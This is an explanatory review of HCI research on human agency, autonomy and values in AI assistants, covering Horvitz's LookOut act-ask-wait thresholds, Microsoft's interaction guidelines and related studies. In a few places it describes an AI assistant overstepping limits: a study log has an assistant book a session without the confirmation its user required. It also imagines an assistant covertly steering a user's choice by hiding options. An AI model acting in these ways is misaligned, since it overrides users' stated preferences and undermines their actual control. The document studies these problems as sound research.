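# Human agency and human values in AI interfaces: what human-computer interaction research asks of designers

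## What interface researchers mean by human agency and human values

Human-computer interaction (HCI) research studies how people use computers and how designers should build interfaces. HCI researchers have long asked designers to leave people in control of the systems they use and to build systems that reflect what those people value. Both requests are harder to define precisely when software acts on someone's behalf, as AI assistants now do.

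Suppose you ask an assistant to find an hour with a colleague next week. It reads both calendars, picks Thursday at eight in the morning, sends the invitation and tells you the meeting is booked. Whether you caused this, whether you wanted it and whether it fits what you care about are separate questions, and their answers could differ. You caused the meeting in the sense that it wouldn't exist without your request, although the assistant picked the time. You wanted a meeting, but perhaps not this one. If you walk your daughter to school at eight, the booking conflicts with something you care about.

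Human agency is a person's capacity to cause outcomes by their own actions ("Did I cause this?"). A person has autonomy when they govern their own actions by their own goals and values ("Did I want it?"). Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, trace "agency" to the Latin for setting in motion and "autonomy" to the Greek for self-law. Human values are what people consider important in life, such as privacy, fairness or faith, as distinct from what they happen to click on ("Does it fit what I care about?").

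Engineers also use "autonomy" for machines, which causes confusion. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which an AI agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks without being told each step. By that definition, an assistant gains autonomy, or more plainly independence, every time it stops asking you things.

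### The rule about control and the need for autonomy

The best-known demand for user control comes from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who first published eight rules for interface design in 1985. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* quotes an older wording of the seventh rule, "support an internal locus of control". In psychology, people with an internal locus of control see their own actions as the causes of events. In *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design*, Shneiderman (2016) now words the rule as "Keep users in control". He explains that people who know an interface well want "the sense that they are in charge" of it, and that they dislike surprises, tedious data entry and being unable to get the result they want.

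The word "sense" refers to felt control, the experience of being in control, as distinct from actual control, which is the influence a person's choices have on what the system does. When someone drags a file into a folder and watches it land there, the two mostly coincide, so a designer can aim at one and get the other. With the meeting assistant, they can differ. A friendly summary and a large "undo" button might make you feel in charge of a calendar that the assistant is arranging.

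HCI researchers who write about autonomy often borrow from self-determination theory, an account of motivation by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci. According to the theory, people have three basic psychological needs (autonomy, competence and relatedness to others), and their well-being depends on meeting them. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory's definition of the need for autonomy as a need to experience willingness and to find one's actions, thoughts and feelings authentic and self-endorsed. When something frustrates this need, people feel conflict and pressure. Autonomy in this sense does not require independence. An employee who trusts her employer and shares the firm's goals can follow clear instructions and still be autonomous.

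According to this theory, having a choice only makes people more likely to do things they endorse. An assistant that booked the hour you would have picked might therefore leave your autonomy intact, even though you didn't pick it. That seems right, but the theory defines the need for autonomy by how people experience their actions, so a questionnaire based on it measures how willing people felt but doesn't show who decided.

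### What 161 papers meant by the words

Bennett and colleagues studied how HCI researchers had been using "agency" and "autonomy". In May 2022 they searched six publication venues, chiefly the field's main conference, CHI, for papers with either word in the abstract or keywords. They found 207 papers, dropped 46 that did not discuss human agency or autonomy, and kept 161, published from 1990 to 2022. To build a coding scheme, Bennett read 77 papers, labelled their passages with 466 codes and grouped these into seven categories. Bennett then coded all 161 papers. A second author independently coded 13 of them as a check, so the counts rest largely on one reader's judgement.

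Only 58 papers defined either term. Another 47 implied a meaning through their use of the word, and in 55 the meaning was unclear or shifted. Some of the definitions did little to clarify the term, such as one paper's circular explanation of players' autonomy as "a sense of freedom and autonomy to play the game as desired".

Bennett and colleagues also could not tell why 57 of the 161 papers valued agency and autonomy. Twenty-one papers treated them as good in themselves, 90 as benefiting the user, and 23 as benefiting someone else, such as an employer, with some papers counted more than once. The 90 papers are weaker evidence for giving users control than they may appear. Papers that tied agency to well-being or a sense of self took the link from earlier work in other fields. None of the 161 compared such outcomes before and after people used a system, or followed them over a long period.

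Bennett and colleagues propose that researchers keep both words and say which aspect of them a study concerns. They name four aspects, and a paper could again fall under several.

| Aspect | Papers in the review by Bennett and colleagues | In the meeting example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-causality and identity | Carrying out an action (122), deciding (99), outcomes that match the person's values (41), changes to the person's values or identity (24) | You asked, the assistant chose the hour, and the hour may clash with your family life |
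| Experience and material influence | Material influence (113), experience (79) | Whether your preferences changed the booking, and whether you felt in charge of it |
| Time-scale | Seconds (13), up to a few hours (113), days or longer (77) | One click, one scheduling session, or a year of weeks arranged this way |
| Independence and interdependence | Acting without others (50), relying on or acting with others (54) | Your free choice, and a colleague whose calendar also counts |

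Considering time-scale explains some cases that papers in the review had called paradoxes. People block their own access to distracting apps, giving up control for an evening to pursue goals that take months. People with mild cognitive impairment accepted blocks on risky websites so they could keep browsing by themselves. A researcher who watched only one session would record a loss of agency in both cases and miss the reason for it.

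The distinction between experience and material influence matters more when judging a design. Only 33 papers discussed both, and Bennett and colleagues warn that companies can give people a feeling of control to hide that they are taking actual control away. In one workplace study they cite, staff could schedule their own tasks and make their own decisions, but this led to stress, unaccounted labour and skipped toilet breaks.

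Later reviews offer mixed evidence on whether the definitions have improved. In *Agency in Child–AI Interaction*, Voysey, Vizgirda and colleagues (2026) found that nine of 25 studies of children and AI defined agency, autonomy or empowerment. That is 36%, the same share as in the older and much larger set. Glawe and colleagues found a definition in 18 of 22 robot studies, but the higher share may partly reflect their search terms, which included "self-determination theory" and "basic psychological need" and so favoured papers with a ready-made definition. The robot studies either treat autonomy as a psychological need and measure it by questionnaire, or study the feeling of control over one's actions and measure it mostly by timing experiments. Glawe and colleagues found no study that combined the two approaches.

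### How researchers measure felt control

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of controlling events through one's own actions. They distinguish the feeling of agency, which arises without reflection during the act, from the judgement of agency, which a person makes afterwards when asked who caused an event.

Questionnaires measure people's judgement of their own agency. Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *The Sense of Agency Scale*, developed one about people's general beliefs in their own agency, apart from any particular event. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, adapted it into six questions on topics such as control, predictability and responsibility, and had 21 people rate four kinds of household robot. A robot the user steered by remote control scored highest, followed by one the user had taught, even though it then acted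 by itself. Ratings fell by about two points on a five-point scale when a third party was involved, as manufacturer or remote operator, and by about 0.9 when the robot acted by itself. Participants only watched a video and read descriptions, without operating a robot, so their ratings show what people expect to feel rather than any control they actually had.

In the timing method, a person presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the gap. The neuroscientist Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002 that people who press the key deliberately perceive the action and the tone as closer together than they are. When the movement is involuntary, the gap seems longer than it is. The perceived shortening is called intentional binding, and researchers treat it as a sign of the feeling of agency that they can measure without mentioning control. Coyle, Moore and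 colleagues brought the method into HCI in 2012 with *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*. They found that a lot of help from the computer reduced people's sense of agency even when it got them to their goals. In *Empirical evidence for a diminished sense of agency in speech interfaces*, Limerick, Moore and Coyle (2015) compared voice commands with keyboard input and found a weaker sense of agency for voice.

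The experiment closest to the meeting example is recent. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, gave online participants a small game, and analysed data from 47 of them. In some rounds a participant pressed the left or right arrow key, the computer spoke the same direction aloud, and a ghost on the screen moved that way to win or lose ten points. In other rounds the participant could only press the space bar, and the computer picked the direction at random. Binding appeared between the key press and the computer's voice. It did not appear between the voice and the ghost's movement, which was the outcome that counted. (The team had first adjusted the time estimates statistically, which pulls their average towards zero, so the difference between the two gaps is firmer evidence than either figure alone.)

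Binding, the timing measure, was much the same whether or not people had chosen the direction of movement, but their questionnaire ratings differed. Most said they had caused the movement when they chose its direction with the arrow keys, and most said they had not when they used the space bar, which gave them no say in the direction.

Other work gives more reason for caution about binding. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) summarizes experiments in which people perceived the same shortening of the interval between mechanical causes and their effects, with no intention involved, and others in which voluntary and passive movements produced similar binding. But *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* reports that binding weakened step by step as automation increased, in line with both participants' ratings and their actual level of control. Binding probably responds to perceived causation,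 which accompanies control in some set-ups but not in others.

Questionnaires have a different weakness, which is that people can report control they didn't have. In the magician's forced choice, Toida's main subject, the performer steers a spectator towards a particular card, and the spectator reports having chosen freely. An assistant scheduling a meeting could do much the same by offering you three morning slots without telling you it had dropped every afternoon one. You would pick a morning and might still give your control the highest rating. To measure actual control, a researcher has to change what the person chooses, hold everything else fixed and see whether the result changes. In this example, the researcher could have you ask for an afternoon and check whether the meeting moves.

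### Overreliance and friction

Overreliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong or does not fit the user's need. An example would be leaving the eight o'clock meeting in place because the assistant put it there, even though it makes you miss the walk to school. Acceptance alone does not prove overreliance. In one study that Voysey and colleagues reviewed, a child copied out a story an AI had written and said, "I'm done, I like the story, so why should I change it?" The child could have approved of the story or been resigned to it, and Voysey and colleagues note that children's control was easiest to see when they refused what the system offered. To show overreliance, a researcher needs an independent standard for the output, either a correct answer or a need the person has stated.

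Friction is time or effort that a design adds on purpose so that the user thinks before accepting something. For example, a scheduling assistant might show you the proposed time and wait for a yes before it sends the invitation. Shneiderman's list includes an early example, a required confirmation before the delete command takes effect. He says such exceptions should be few, and his complaint about tedious data entry explains why. Each extra step helps keep the user in control, but it also tries the patience that his rule about control was meant to protect.

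Didion and colleagues argue that designers should get users to stop and judge their own responsibility for the outcome, because people do not automatically feel that they caused what a computer does on their instructions. Neither of their experiments tested a design that does this.

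## LookOut, 1999: when an assistant should act, ask or wait

In 1999 Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, described LookOut, an assistant that read people's email and offered to put meetings in their calendars. He gave it a rule for deciding, for each message, whether to open the calendar unasked, ask first, or do nothing. Two years earlier, interface researchers had publicly debated whether software should take this kind of initiative at all.

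### The debate of 1997

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from debates the two held at two conferences that year. Pattie Maes ran a group at MIT's Media Laboratory that built software agents, programs that learn a user's interests and act on their behalf. Ben Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, an interface style in which the user acts on visible objects and sees immediate, reversible effects. His example was FilmFinder, which shows about 1,500 films as coloured points arranged by year and popularity. The user drags a slider to rule out long films, and the display updates within a tenth of a second.

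Shneiderman argued mainly that people can take responsibility for a result when they can see their options and predict what each action will do. His paper *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* added that even occasional surprises put people off a system that adapts to them. They have to stop and work out what changed, and then they may worry about what will change next. Asking permission first helps, he wrote, but the question can break their concentration.

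Maes argued that people delegate when they are overloaded. The web, she said, was too disordered and changed too fast for anyone to lay it out on a screen, and people had more to keep track of than they had attention for. She also said she wouldn't want to repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, let sellers set price limits and leave the haggling to an agent. A person could tell the agent to sell a second-hand CD for $12, to go no lower than $9 and to take up to two months.

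She gave the same reply on control, saying that delegating means giving up the details and that users should be able to bypass the agent when they want to. She added that she chose tasks in which mistakes did little harm, such as suggesting a web page nobody wanted. Shneiderman conceded "half a point". He said software could adapt out of sight, much as an engine adjusts to the temperature while the key and the pedal keep working as the driver expects. He kept his objection about responsibility and later illustrated it with photographs of one of the debates. A colleague had taken them with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and most were blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for poor instructions, the colleague for pressing the button, and perhaps the manufacturer.

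By the end of the debate, Shneiderman and Maes agreed more than its title suggests. Both wanted users to feel in control, which is a weaker requirement than being in control. Neither cited an experiment comparing how people did the same task with an agent and by direct manipulation, although Shneiderman closed by calling for tests with real users and realistic tasks.

### What LookOut did with an email

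In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz wanted to combine the two approaches. A mixed-initiative interface lets either the user or the system start an action. His working example, LookOut, was built on Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar program.

When a user opened a message such as "Could we grab lunch tomorrow?", LookOut ran its header, subject and text through a classifier, a program that sorts text by patterns learned from examples. This one was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. It estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something or look at the calendar. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and acted if it was high.

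When LookOut acted, it did less than many agents do today. It worked out the date by counting from the day the sender wrote, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's message meant today. It opened the calendar and filled in an appointment form, which the user could correct before saving. If it guessed wrong, an unwanted window briefly distracted the user.

Horvitz's team also recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves. Users spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers to match.

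Horvitz listed twelve principles for such systems, three of which bear most directly on control. The first is that people should be able to start or stop the service easily. LookOut kept an icon on the screen so that users could ask for help it hadn't offered, and they could dismiss the assistant by closing its message or, in a version with speech, by saying "go away".

Another principle is that a wrong guess should disturb the user as little as possible. If LookOut asked a question and got no answer, it waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when it estimated that the user probably wanted help.

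The third is to do less when unsure. If LookOut couldn't find a day and time in the message, it showed the relevant week and let the user pick. Cautious users could also run it in a manual mode, in which a red tick on the icon showed when it would have acted. Microsoft's eighteen guidelines from 2019 include similar advice on starting and dismissing help.

### The threshold for acting

Horvitz used expected utility to work out how probable it must be that the user has the goal of scheduling before acting is better than doing nothing. Expected utility scores each possible outcome by how good it is for the user and weights the scores by how likely the outcomes are. A stands for acting, G for the user having the goal of scheduling, and p for the estimated probability of G. There are four outcomes, since the user either has the goal or doesn't and the system either acts or doesn't.

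Expected utility of acting = p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, not G)

Expected utility of not acting = p × u(not A, G) + (1 − p) × u(not A, not G)

At the threshold, p*, the two are equal. Collecting the terms gives:

p* × [u(A, G) − u(not A, G)] = (1 − p*) × [u(not A, not G) − u(A, not G)]

The bracket on the left is the benefit of help to someone who wants it. The bracket on the right is the harm of help to someone who doesn't. Solving for p* gives:

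p* = [u(not A, not G) − u(A, not G)] / ([u(not A, not G) − u(A, not G)] + [u(A, G) − u(not A, G)])

The threshold is the harm divided by the sum of harm and benefit. If the two are equal, the system should act whenever the goal is more likely than not. If the harm is twice the benefit, it should act only when the probability of the goal is above two-thirds.

Some made-up utilities show how this works, including for the option of asking.

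| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ask first | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

The benefit of wanted help is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the harm of unwanted help is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Without the option to ask, the threshold for acting is 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 0.57.

Asking is slightly worse than acting if the user wants the meeting, and much better if the user doesn't. If p is the probability that the user wants it, the expected utility is 0.8 + 0.05p for asking, 1 − 0.6p for doing nothing and 0.2 + 0.8p for acting. So the system waits when p is below 0.31, asks when p is between 0.31 and 0.80, and acts when p is higher. Asking helps most when p is about 0.57, where acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.66 and asking is worth 0.83.

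This depends on questions disturbing the user very little. If the user is concentrating on something else and the utility of asking falls by 0.2 in both columns, asking is never the best option, and the single threshold of 0.57 applies again. The calculation can account for Shneiderman's complaint that a request for permission is also an interruption by giving asking a lower utility.

Now make a wrong action costlier and leave everything else alone.

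| Utility of an unwanted action | Threshold without asking | Wait below | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (a stray calendar window) | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 0 (an invitation sent in error) | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| −1 (an unwanted purchase) | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

(Horvitz's scale runs from zero to one, but a negative utility causes no problem, because stretching or shifting all the utilities together doesn't change the thresholds.) The lower threshold stays the same because the choice between waiting and asking doesn't depend on the utility of acting. An assistant that handles money would therefore wait as often as before, but it would ask in many cases where a calendar assistant would act. Consumer agents now take such actions unprompted. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026, Fortune) reports that OpenAI's Dots can send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts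 the user connects.

### Who sets the utilities

LookOut came with default utilities, but users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly. This gave users a good deal of control if they used it, though Horvitz doesn't report whether anyone did. Many people seem unlikely to have worked out whether an unwanted window had a utility of 0.2 or 0.4 for them, so most probably kept the defaults. In that case, the designer decided how often LookOut interrupted them.

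Suppose a company sets the default utility of an unwanted action at 0.7 instead of 0.2, perhaps because it earns money when its assistant completes tasks. The assistant would then act when the probability that the user wants the action is above 0.40, instead of 0.80, and nothing on the screen would show the user why it acted more readily. The calculation also counts only the user's utilities, so it leaves out other stakeholders, such as a colleague who loses time to a mistaken lunch invitation.

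If consent is treated as one more utility, the rule favours acting whenever the expected benefit is large enough, even if the user has never agreed to this kind of action. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that builds on Horvitz's approach, therefore takes permission out of the trade-off. The system first removes every action the user hasn't authorised, then compares the utilities of those that remain. It may still ask for permission, but it may not infer permission because the user accepted similar help before.

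A study in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) supports treating permission separately. Its 30 participants read logs of an assistant's behaviour over a simulated week. In one log, a person taking a language class tells the assistant always to get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On the second day it asks, and the person agrees. On the fourth day it books a 15-minute session without asking and reports it afterwards. The session clashes with nothing and is the kind the person had approved before.

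Across the logs, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the assistant stopped respecting such preferences, and rose by only 1.27 points when it started respecting them again. In one sequence, the assistant behaved well, overstepped once and then behaved well again. Readers rated its final action as appropriate (4.71), but their trust ended at 3.43, down from 4.43 at the start. They were judging someone else's assistant from a written record, so trust could fall by a different amount in daily use.

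Horvitz's framework can accommodate these people. He assumed that someone who wants a meeting would usually rather have it booked than be asked about it, which is wrong for a person who has said "ask me first". If being asked is better for them whether or not they want the meeting, no probability that they want it is high enough to justify booking it without asking. But somebody has to enter those utilities, or the assistant has to learn them, and current agents don't learn them well. Oh and colleagues also tested 23 combinations of AI model and supporting software on simulated users who differed in whether they wanted an assistant to prepare material, make a suggestion or carry out the task. The best model, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preference 52.4% of the time, and the others did so 39% to 51% of the time. Giving another model, GPT 5.6-Sol, more time to reason improved its work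 on the tasks, but its scores for trust levelled off.

### When the probability is wrong

How well the thresholds work depends on the accuracy of the estimate that the system compares with them. LookOut's estimates may be inaccurate because half of the messages in its training set were about scheduling, which is probably not true of most inboxes.

If a phrase appears in 40% of scheduling messages and 10% of others, then among 500 messages of each kind it appears in 200 scheduling messages and 50 others. A classifier trained on them would learn that the phrase signals scheduling with a probability of 0.80. But in an inbox of 1,000 messages where only 100 concern scheduling, the phrase appears in 40 of those and 90 of the rest, so the true probability is 40 in 130, or 0.31. With the utilities above, LookOut would be close to the threshold for acting when it should be close to the threshold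 for waiting. At the true probability, acting is worth 0.45 to the user, while asking or waiting is worth 0.82.

Horvitz doesn't report how closely LookOut's probabilities matched what users did. The system could improve with use, because it stored messages and periodically retrained on them. It could also learn from some cases where it had stayed silent, because it labelled a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it. Many later assistants lack such a signal. Tang and colleagues point out that an assistant receives a rejection when it makes a poor suggestion, but when it stays silent it often gets no feedback on whether the person needed help. If it then learns only from acceptances, it will favour moments when people are likely to say yes and may neglect others who would have benefited.

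Even an accurate probability may not be enough to decide whether to act. Two messages can be equally likely to call for a meeting while LookOut has a clear date for one and only a vague guess for the other. Acting on the vague one is worth less, so a single fixed threshold will be wrong for at least one of them. Waiting can also be worth more than a score based only on the present moment, because the system may learn something in the next minute and can still act then.

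### A goal is not a value

Even if all of this were fixed and LookOut's estimates were perfect, it would estimate only whether you want to schedule something from this email now. It learned to do that from what people did after reading their messages. If someone agrees to every evening meeting and regrets it by Friday, LookOut would correctly predict that they want to schedule each one and help them fill their evenings faster.

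In the example of the eight o'clock meeting, LookOut could correctly infer that you wanted to meet your colleague and still have no information about the walk to school. Better analysis of the colleague's email would not have revealed it. Asking "Shall I book this?" might prompt you to remember the walk, but the question is about the booking, and if you said yes in a hurry, the system would learn only that you accept bookings at eight.

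More recent proposals try to widen what the assistant considers. *Vision* (2026) describes future assistants that would consider their uncertainty about a user's preferences, and whether asking would help, before choosing to act, suggest, ask, wait or stay silent. A home assistant might adjust the lights in a situation where it has often seen the same preference, but only suggest the change in a new one. Tang and colleagues count the long-term outcomes a user endorses separately from the immediate task, and warn against treating acceptance as a reward to maximise. This states the aim better, but someone still has to find out which outcomes the person endorses, and repeated behaviour is poor evidence of that when people do things they regret.

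### Unrequested help on a timer

Horvitz reported no experiment comparing people who scheduled meetings with and without LookOut. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) tested one part of the idea, whether people mind when help starts without a request. They recruited 66 people online to solve Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to free a red one, and split them into three groups of 22. One group had no help. Another could press a button whenever they wanted the computer to make some moves. The third set a timer before each puzzle, for instance "make five moves if I'm idle for ten seconds", and the computer stepped in whenever they paused that long.

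Each puzzle started with a budget of $3, which shrank by one cent a second and by five cents for every move the computer made. Participants received the average remaining budget as a bonus. The computer always followed the shortest solution from the current position, so its moves were equally good for both groups.

All three groups made about equal progress on the five main puzzles. The button and timer groups used similar amounts of help, averaging 24 and 21 moves respectively in the puzzles where they used any. Help reduced wasted moves but didn't save money, and people without it finished with slightly more of their budget than the timer group.

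On a seven-point scale, the timer group rated the help at 5.0 for helpfulness, against 4.1 in the button group, and at 4.8 for quality and sufficiency, against 3.8. Neither difference was statistically significant before adjustment (p = 0.097 and p = 0.063). Both became significant when Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often people had used help or for how far they had got, but not when they adjusted for how much money was left. They made 15 adjusted comparisons across five kinds of rating. Four of the p-values fell below the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the lowest was 0.028, so this is suggestive evidence at best.

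Still, people showed no sign of resenting help they hadn't asked for at that moment. Luo and colleagues say the timer group didn't report a loss of agency, and one participant described the help as "a gentle nudge". But these people had chosen the length of the pause and the number of moves, and they could stop the computer partway through. The timer followed those settings and involved no guess about what they wanted, so it was closer to Kasbah's price limits than to LookOut's classifier. We can't tell from this experiment how people would have reacted to an assistant that picked its own moments. The experiment also lasted a single session of about half an hour and used puzzles with one clear goal.

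The group without help said what help they would have liked. Of the 12 who planned their moves systematically, ten wanted help only on request. Of the nine who worked by trial and error, five wanted it to appear after failed attempts. Either default, applied to everyone, would have disappointed a good part of the group.

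## Microsoft's eighteen guidelines for human-AI interaction, 2019

Twenty years after LookOut, advice on designing AI features was scattered across research papers, company documents and magazine articles. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed it into eighteen short rules. Horvitz was one of the paper's thirteen authors, nearly all of whom worked at Microsoft. Eight of the rules correspond to principles in his LookOut paper.

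### How the team made the list

The team collected 168 recommendations and grouped them into 35 ideas. They dropped ideas that were too vague to design for (such as "build trust"), too specific to one kind of product, or not particular to AI, which left 20. Eleven team members then looked for examples of these in 13 products or features, and merged, split and cut guidelines until they had 18.

Next, 49 people who worked in or studied HCI tried the rules on 20 popular products, two from each of ten categories such as navigation, email and online shopping. Each person examined one feature and recorded where it followed or broke each rule. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the team had 785 judgements. The product followed the rule in 313 of them, broke it in 277, and fell in between in 89. In the other 106, the participant thought the rule didn't apply. The team then reworded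 nine rules, mostly ones that participants had mixed up, and eleven more practitioners preferred the new wording for eight of the nine.

*A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) compared guidelines from Google, Apple and Microsoft, and only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its own. Microsoft's evaluation tested whether designers could understand the guidelines and find examples of them, but not whether people fared better with products that followed them. Amershi and colleagues counted violations of a guideline as evidence that it was relevant, so a guideline that products broke without harming anyone would have passed.

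### Nine of the rules in an email filter

Seven of the eighteen guidelines relate most directly to control and two to values. The table applies these nine to an email filter that separates important messages from the rest, a type of feature that participants examined.

| Rule and its number | What it could change in the filter |
|---|---|
| Support efficient invocation (7) | A button sorts the inbox when the filter hasn't done so |
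| Support efficient dismissal (8) | One click brings back the unsorted inbox |
| Support efficient correction (9) | The user can drag a misfiled message to the right place |
| Scope services when in doubt (10) | A message the filter can't classify stays in the main inbox |
| Encourage granular feedback (15) | The user can mark a single message as important |
| Convey the consequences of user actions (16) | A note explains what marking it will do to later messages from that sender |
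| Provide global controls (17) | A setting makes all mail from chosen people important |
| Match relevant social norms (5) | Messages from the user's manager don't end up among the newsletters |
| Mitigate social biases (6) | The filter doesn't favour senders with Western names |

The real products did some of this. In one, a participant could mark messages as important but couldn't tell exactly what effect that had. In the other, the only setting turned the filter on or off. The filter didn't indicate when its results were uncertain, and it didn't clearly prioritize messages from a manager.

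These rules give users different amounts of actual control. Dragging a message out of the wrong folder works at once, and the user can see that it has. Marking a message as important may not change how the filter treats later messages. A company could add an "important" button, show a note promising to learn from it and leave the sorting unchanged, and a designer inspecting the screen would judge that it had followed both rules. A working global setting gives more control than either action because it covers every future message. The rule calling for global controls was also one of those that products broke much more often than they followed.

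Participants rated the two rules about values as the least clear. One asked, "Who defines what is undesirable and unfair?" Another thought that walking directions couldn't be biased, but a colleague pointed out that the app assumed every walker was healthy and offered no way to set a slower pace. Norms and values can also conflict. Putting the manager's messages first follows a workplace norm, but a user may care more about a message from their child's school.

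### People prefer the rules on paper

In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) tested each guideline in a separate online survey of about 72 people. Each respondent read about two fictional products that differed only in whether they followed the guideline, rated both on questions such as how much in control they would feel, and then chose one. Two surveys failed because respondents didn't see the intended difference. In the other sixteen, 904 of the 1,043 people whose answers counted (87%) chose the product that followed the guideline.

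Each effect size below is the share of variation in the answers explained by the difference between the products. Li and colleagues call 0.02 small, 0.13 medium and 0.26 large. They warn against ranking the rules by these numbers because the surveys described different products.

| Rule | What the product that followed it did | Chose it | Effect on feeling in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Had a button to request slide designs | 97% | 0.21 |
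| Dismissal | Had a button to remove the suggested designs | 92% | 0.23 |
| Correction | Let users alter a design they had picked | 93% | 0.32 |
| When in doubt | Listed possible words instead of completing one | 94% | 0.20 |
| Granular feedback | Took feedback on suggested charts | 91% | Small |
| Global controls | Let users name contacts whose email is always important | 89% | 0.10 |
| Timing (rule 3) | Held back notifications when the user seemed busy | 81% | 0.16 |

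All of these results measure how much control people expected to feel, because nobody used a product. In the timing survey, people said they would feel more in control with the product even though it decided when to hold back notifications. They may have meant control over their own attention, which would be a sensible answer, but the question doesn't distinguish that from control over the software. Five of the 13 people who preferred the other product said they wanted to keep deciding for themselves when to hold back notifications.

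In the survey on explanations, 64 of the 65 participants chose the product that offered an explanation, and they trusted it more. Participants were told only that an explanation was available, not what it contained. Li and colleagues warn that a useless explanation might raise trust just as much.

On values, respondents disagreed more about manners than about bias. Of 69 respondents, 51 preferred a writing tool that began its corrections with "Consider using" to one that said "You made a mistake", but most of the others preferred the blunt one. Of 68 respondents, 64 preferred a search engine that showed doctors and chief executives of different genders and skin tones. Two of the other four thought it was pushing an agenda.

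The surveys understate the drawbacks of following the rules, because an extra button in a written scenario doesn't clutter anyone's screen. One of the two failed surveys covered conveying consequences, so there is no result for the rule that would help people find out whether their feedback has any effect.

### A slider that may not have been connected

Amershi also worked on an experiment with an assistant much like LookOut. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an imitation of Outlook's inbox in which an assistant highlighted meeting requests. Clicking a highlight brought up a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar. The assistant came in two versions, both right about only half of the emails, which was worse than most people expected. Over 20 emails, the eager version raised eight false alarms and missed two requests, while the cautious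 version raised two false alarms and missed eight requests.

Some participants got a slider for choosing between more detections and fewer. In a first study, with 116 people after exclusions, those with the slider agreed more strongly that they had some control over the assistant's behaviour (5.62 versus 4.67 on a seven-point scale). They answered right after seeing the slider, without trying the assistant at their chosen setting.

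In a second study, 325 people worked through the 20 emails. Kocielnik and colleagues randomly assigned them to the eager or the cautious version and describe no exception for people with the slider, which implies that the slider did not affect the errors people saw. If so, it gave people a feeling of control but no actual control. It still seems to have softened their disappointment with the cautious version. Their acceptance of the assistant fell by 0.17 points with the slider and by 0.81 points without any preparation, although these groups had only 18 and 23 members. The slider made no significant difference with the eager version. People who got the slider, an accuracy figure or some worked examples were no faster or more accurate at the task than people who got nothing.

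People accepted the eager version more readily (5.65 against 5.12 out of seven) and guessed that it was about 13 percentage points more accurate, although both versions were right equally often. The team had predicted the opposite. They suggest that a mistaken highlight is easy to ignore, whereas people had to enter the meeting by hand when the assistant missed a request. The error counts imply that the eager version's inbox held seven real requests and the cautious version's thirteen, so the second group had more scheduling to do, which could explain part of the gap. By Horvitz's rule, an assistant whose unwanted help does so little harm should offer it readily, but someone who finds highlights distracting would still want fewer of them, so a working slider would have been useful.

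### Can automation and control rise together?

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argued that more automation doesn't always mean less human control. If it did, rules like Microsoft's could only slow the loss of control. He criticized a widely used 1978 scale with ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. On that scale, every step towards automation reduces the user's control. Shneiderman proposed measuring automation and human control separately, so that a system could score high on both.

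One of his examples is the phone camera, a more successful case than the blurred photographs of 1997. The phone adjusts the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, while the user frames and previews the picture. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can make an efficient correction by touching the person on the screen, which takes a second.

High-speed trading is a counterexample to the claim. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any human can react, which makes the trader's authority meaningless. Shneiderman accepts that some tasks, such as deploying an airbag or running a pacemaker, leave no time for human control. He says managers can often repair the damage after a market crash if they have good logs of the trades. A firm can also set limits in advance. Both measures give people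 actual control, but over a period of days rather than during the trade itself.

His own example of a pain-relief pump raises a further difficulty. In a simple version, the patient squeezes a trigger to control the size and frequency of doses within safety limits. In the version he rates high on both scales, the patient still squeezes the trigger, but sensors and machine learning choose the dose. This may well be safer, but the patient decides less. Automation and control can rise together when the machine takes over choices that people don't care to make or can easily reverse, as with the camera's focus. But people lose some control when it takes over a choice they wanted to keep, however good the rest of the design is.

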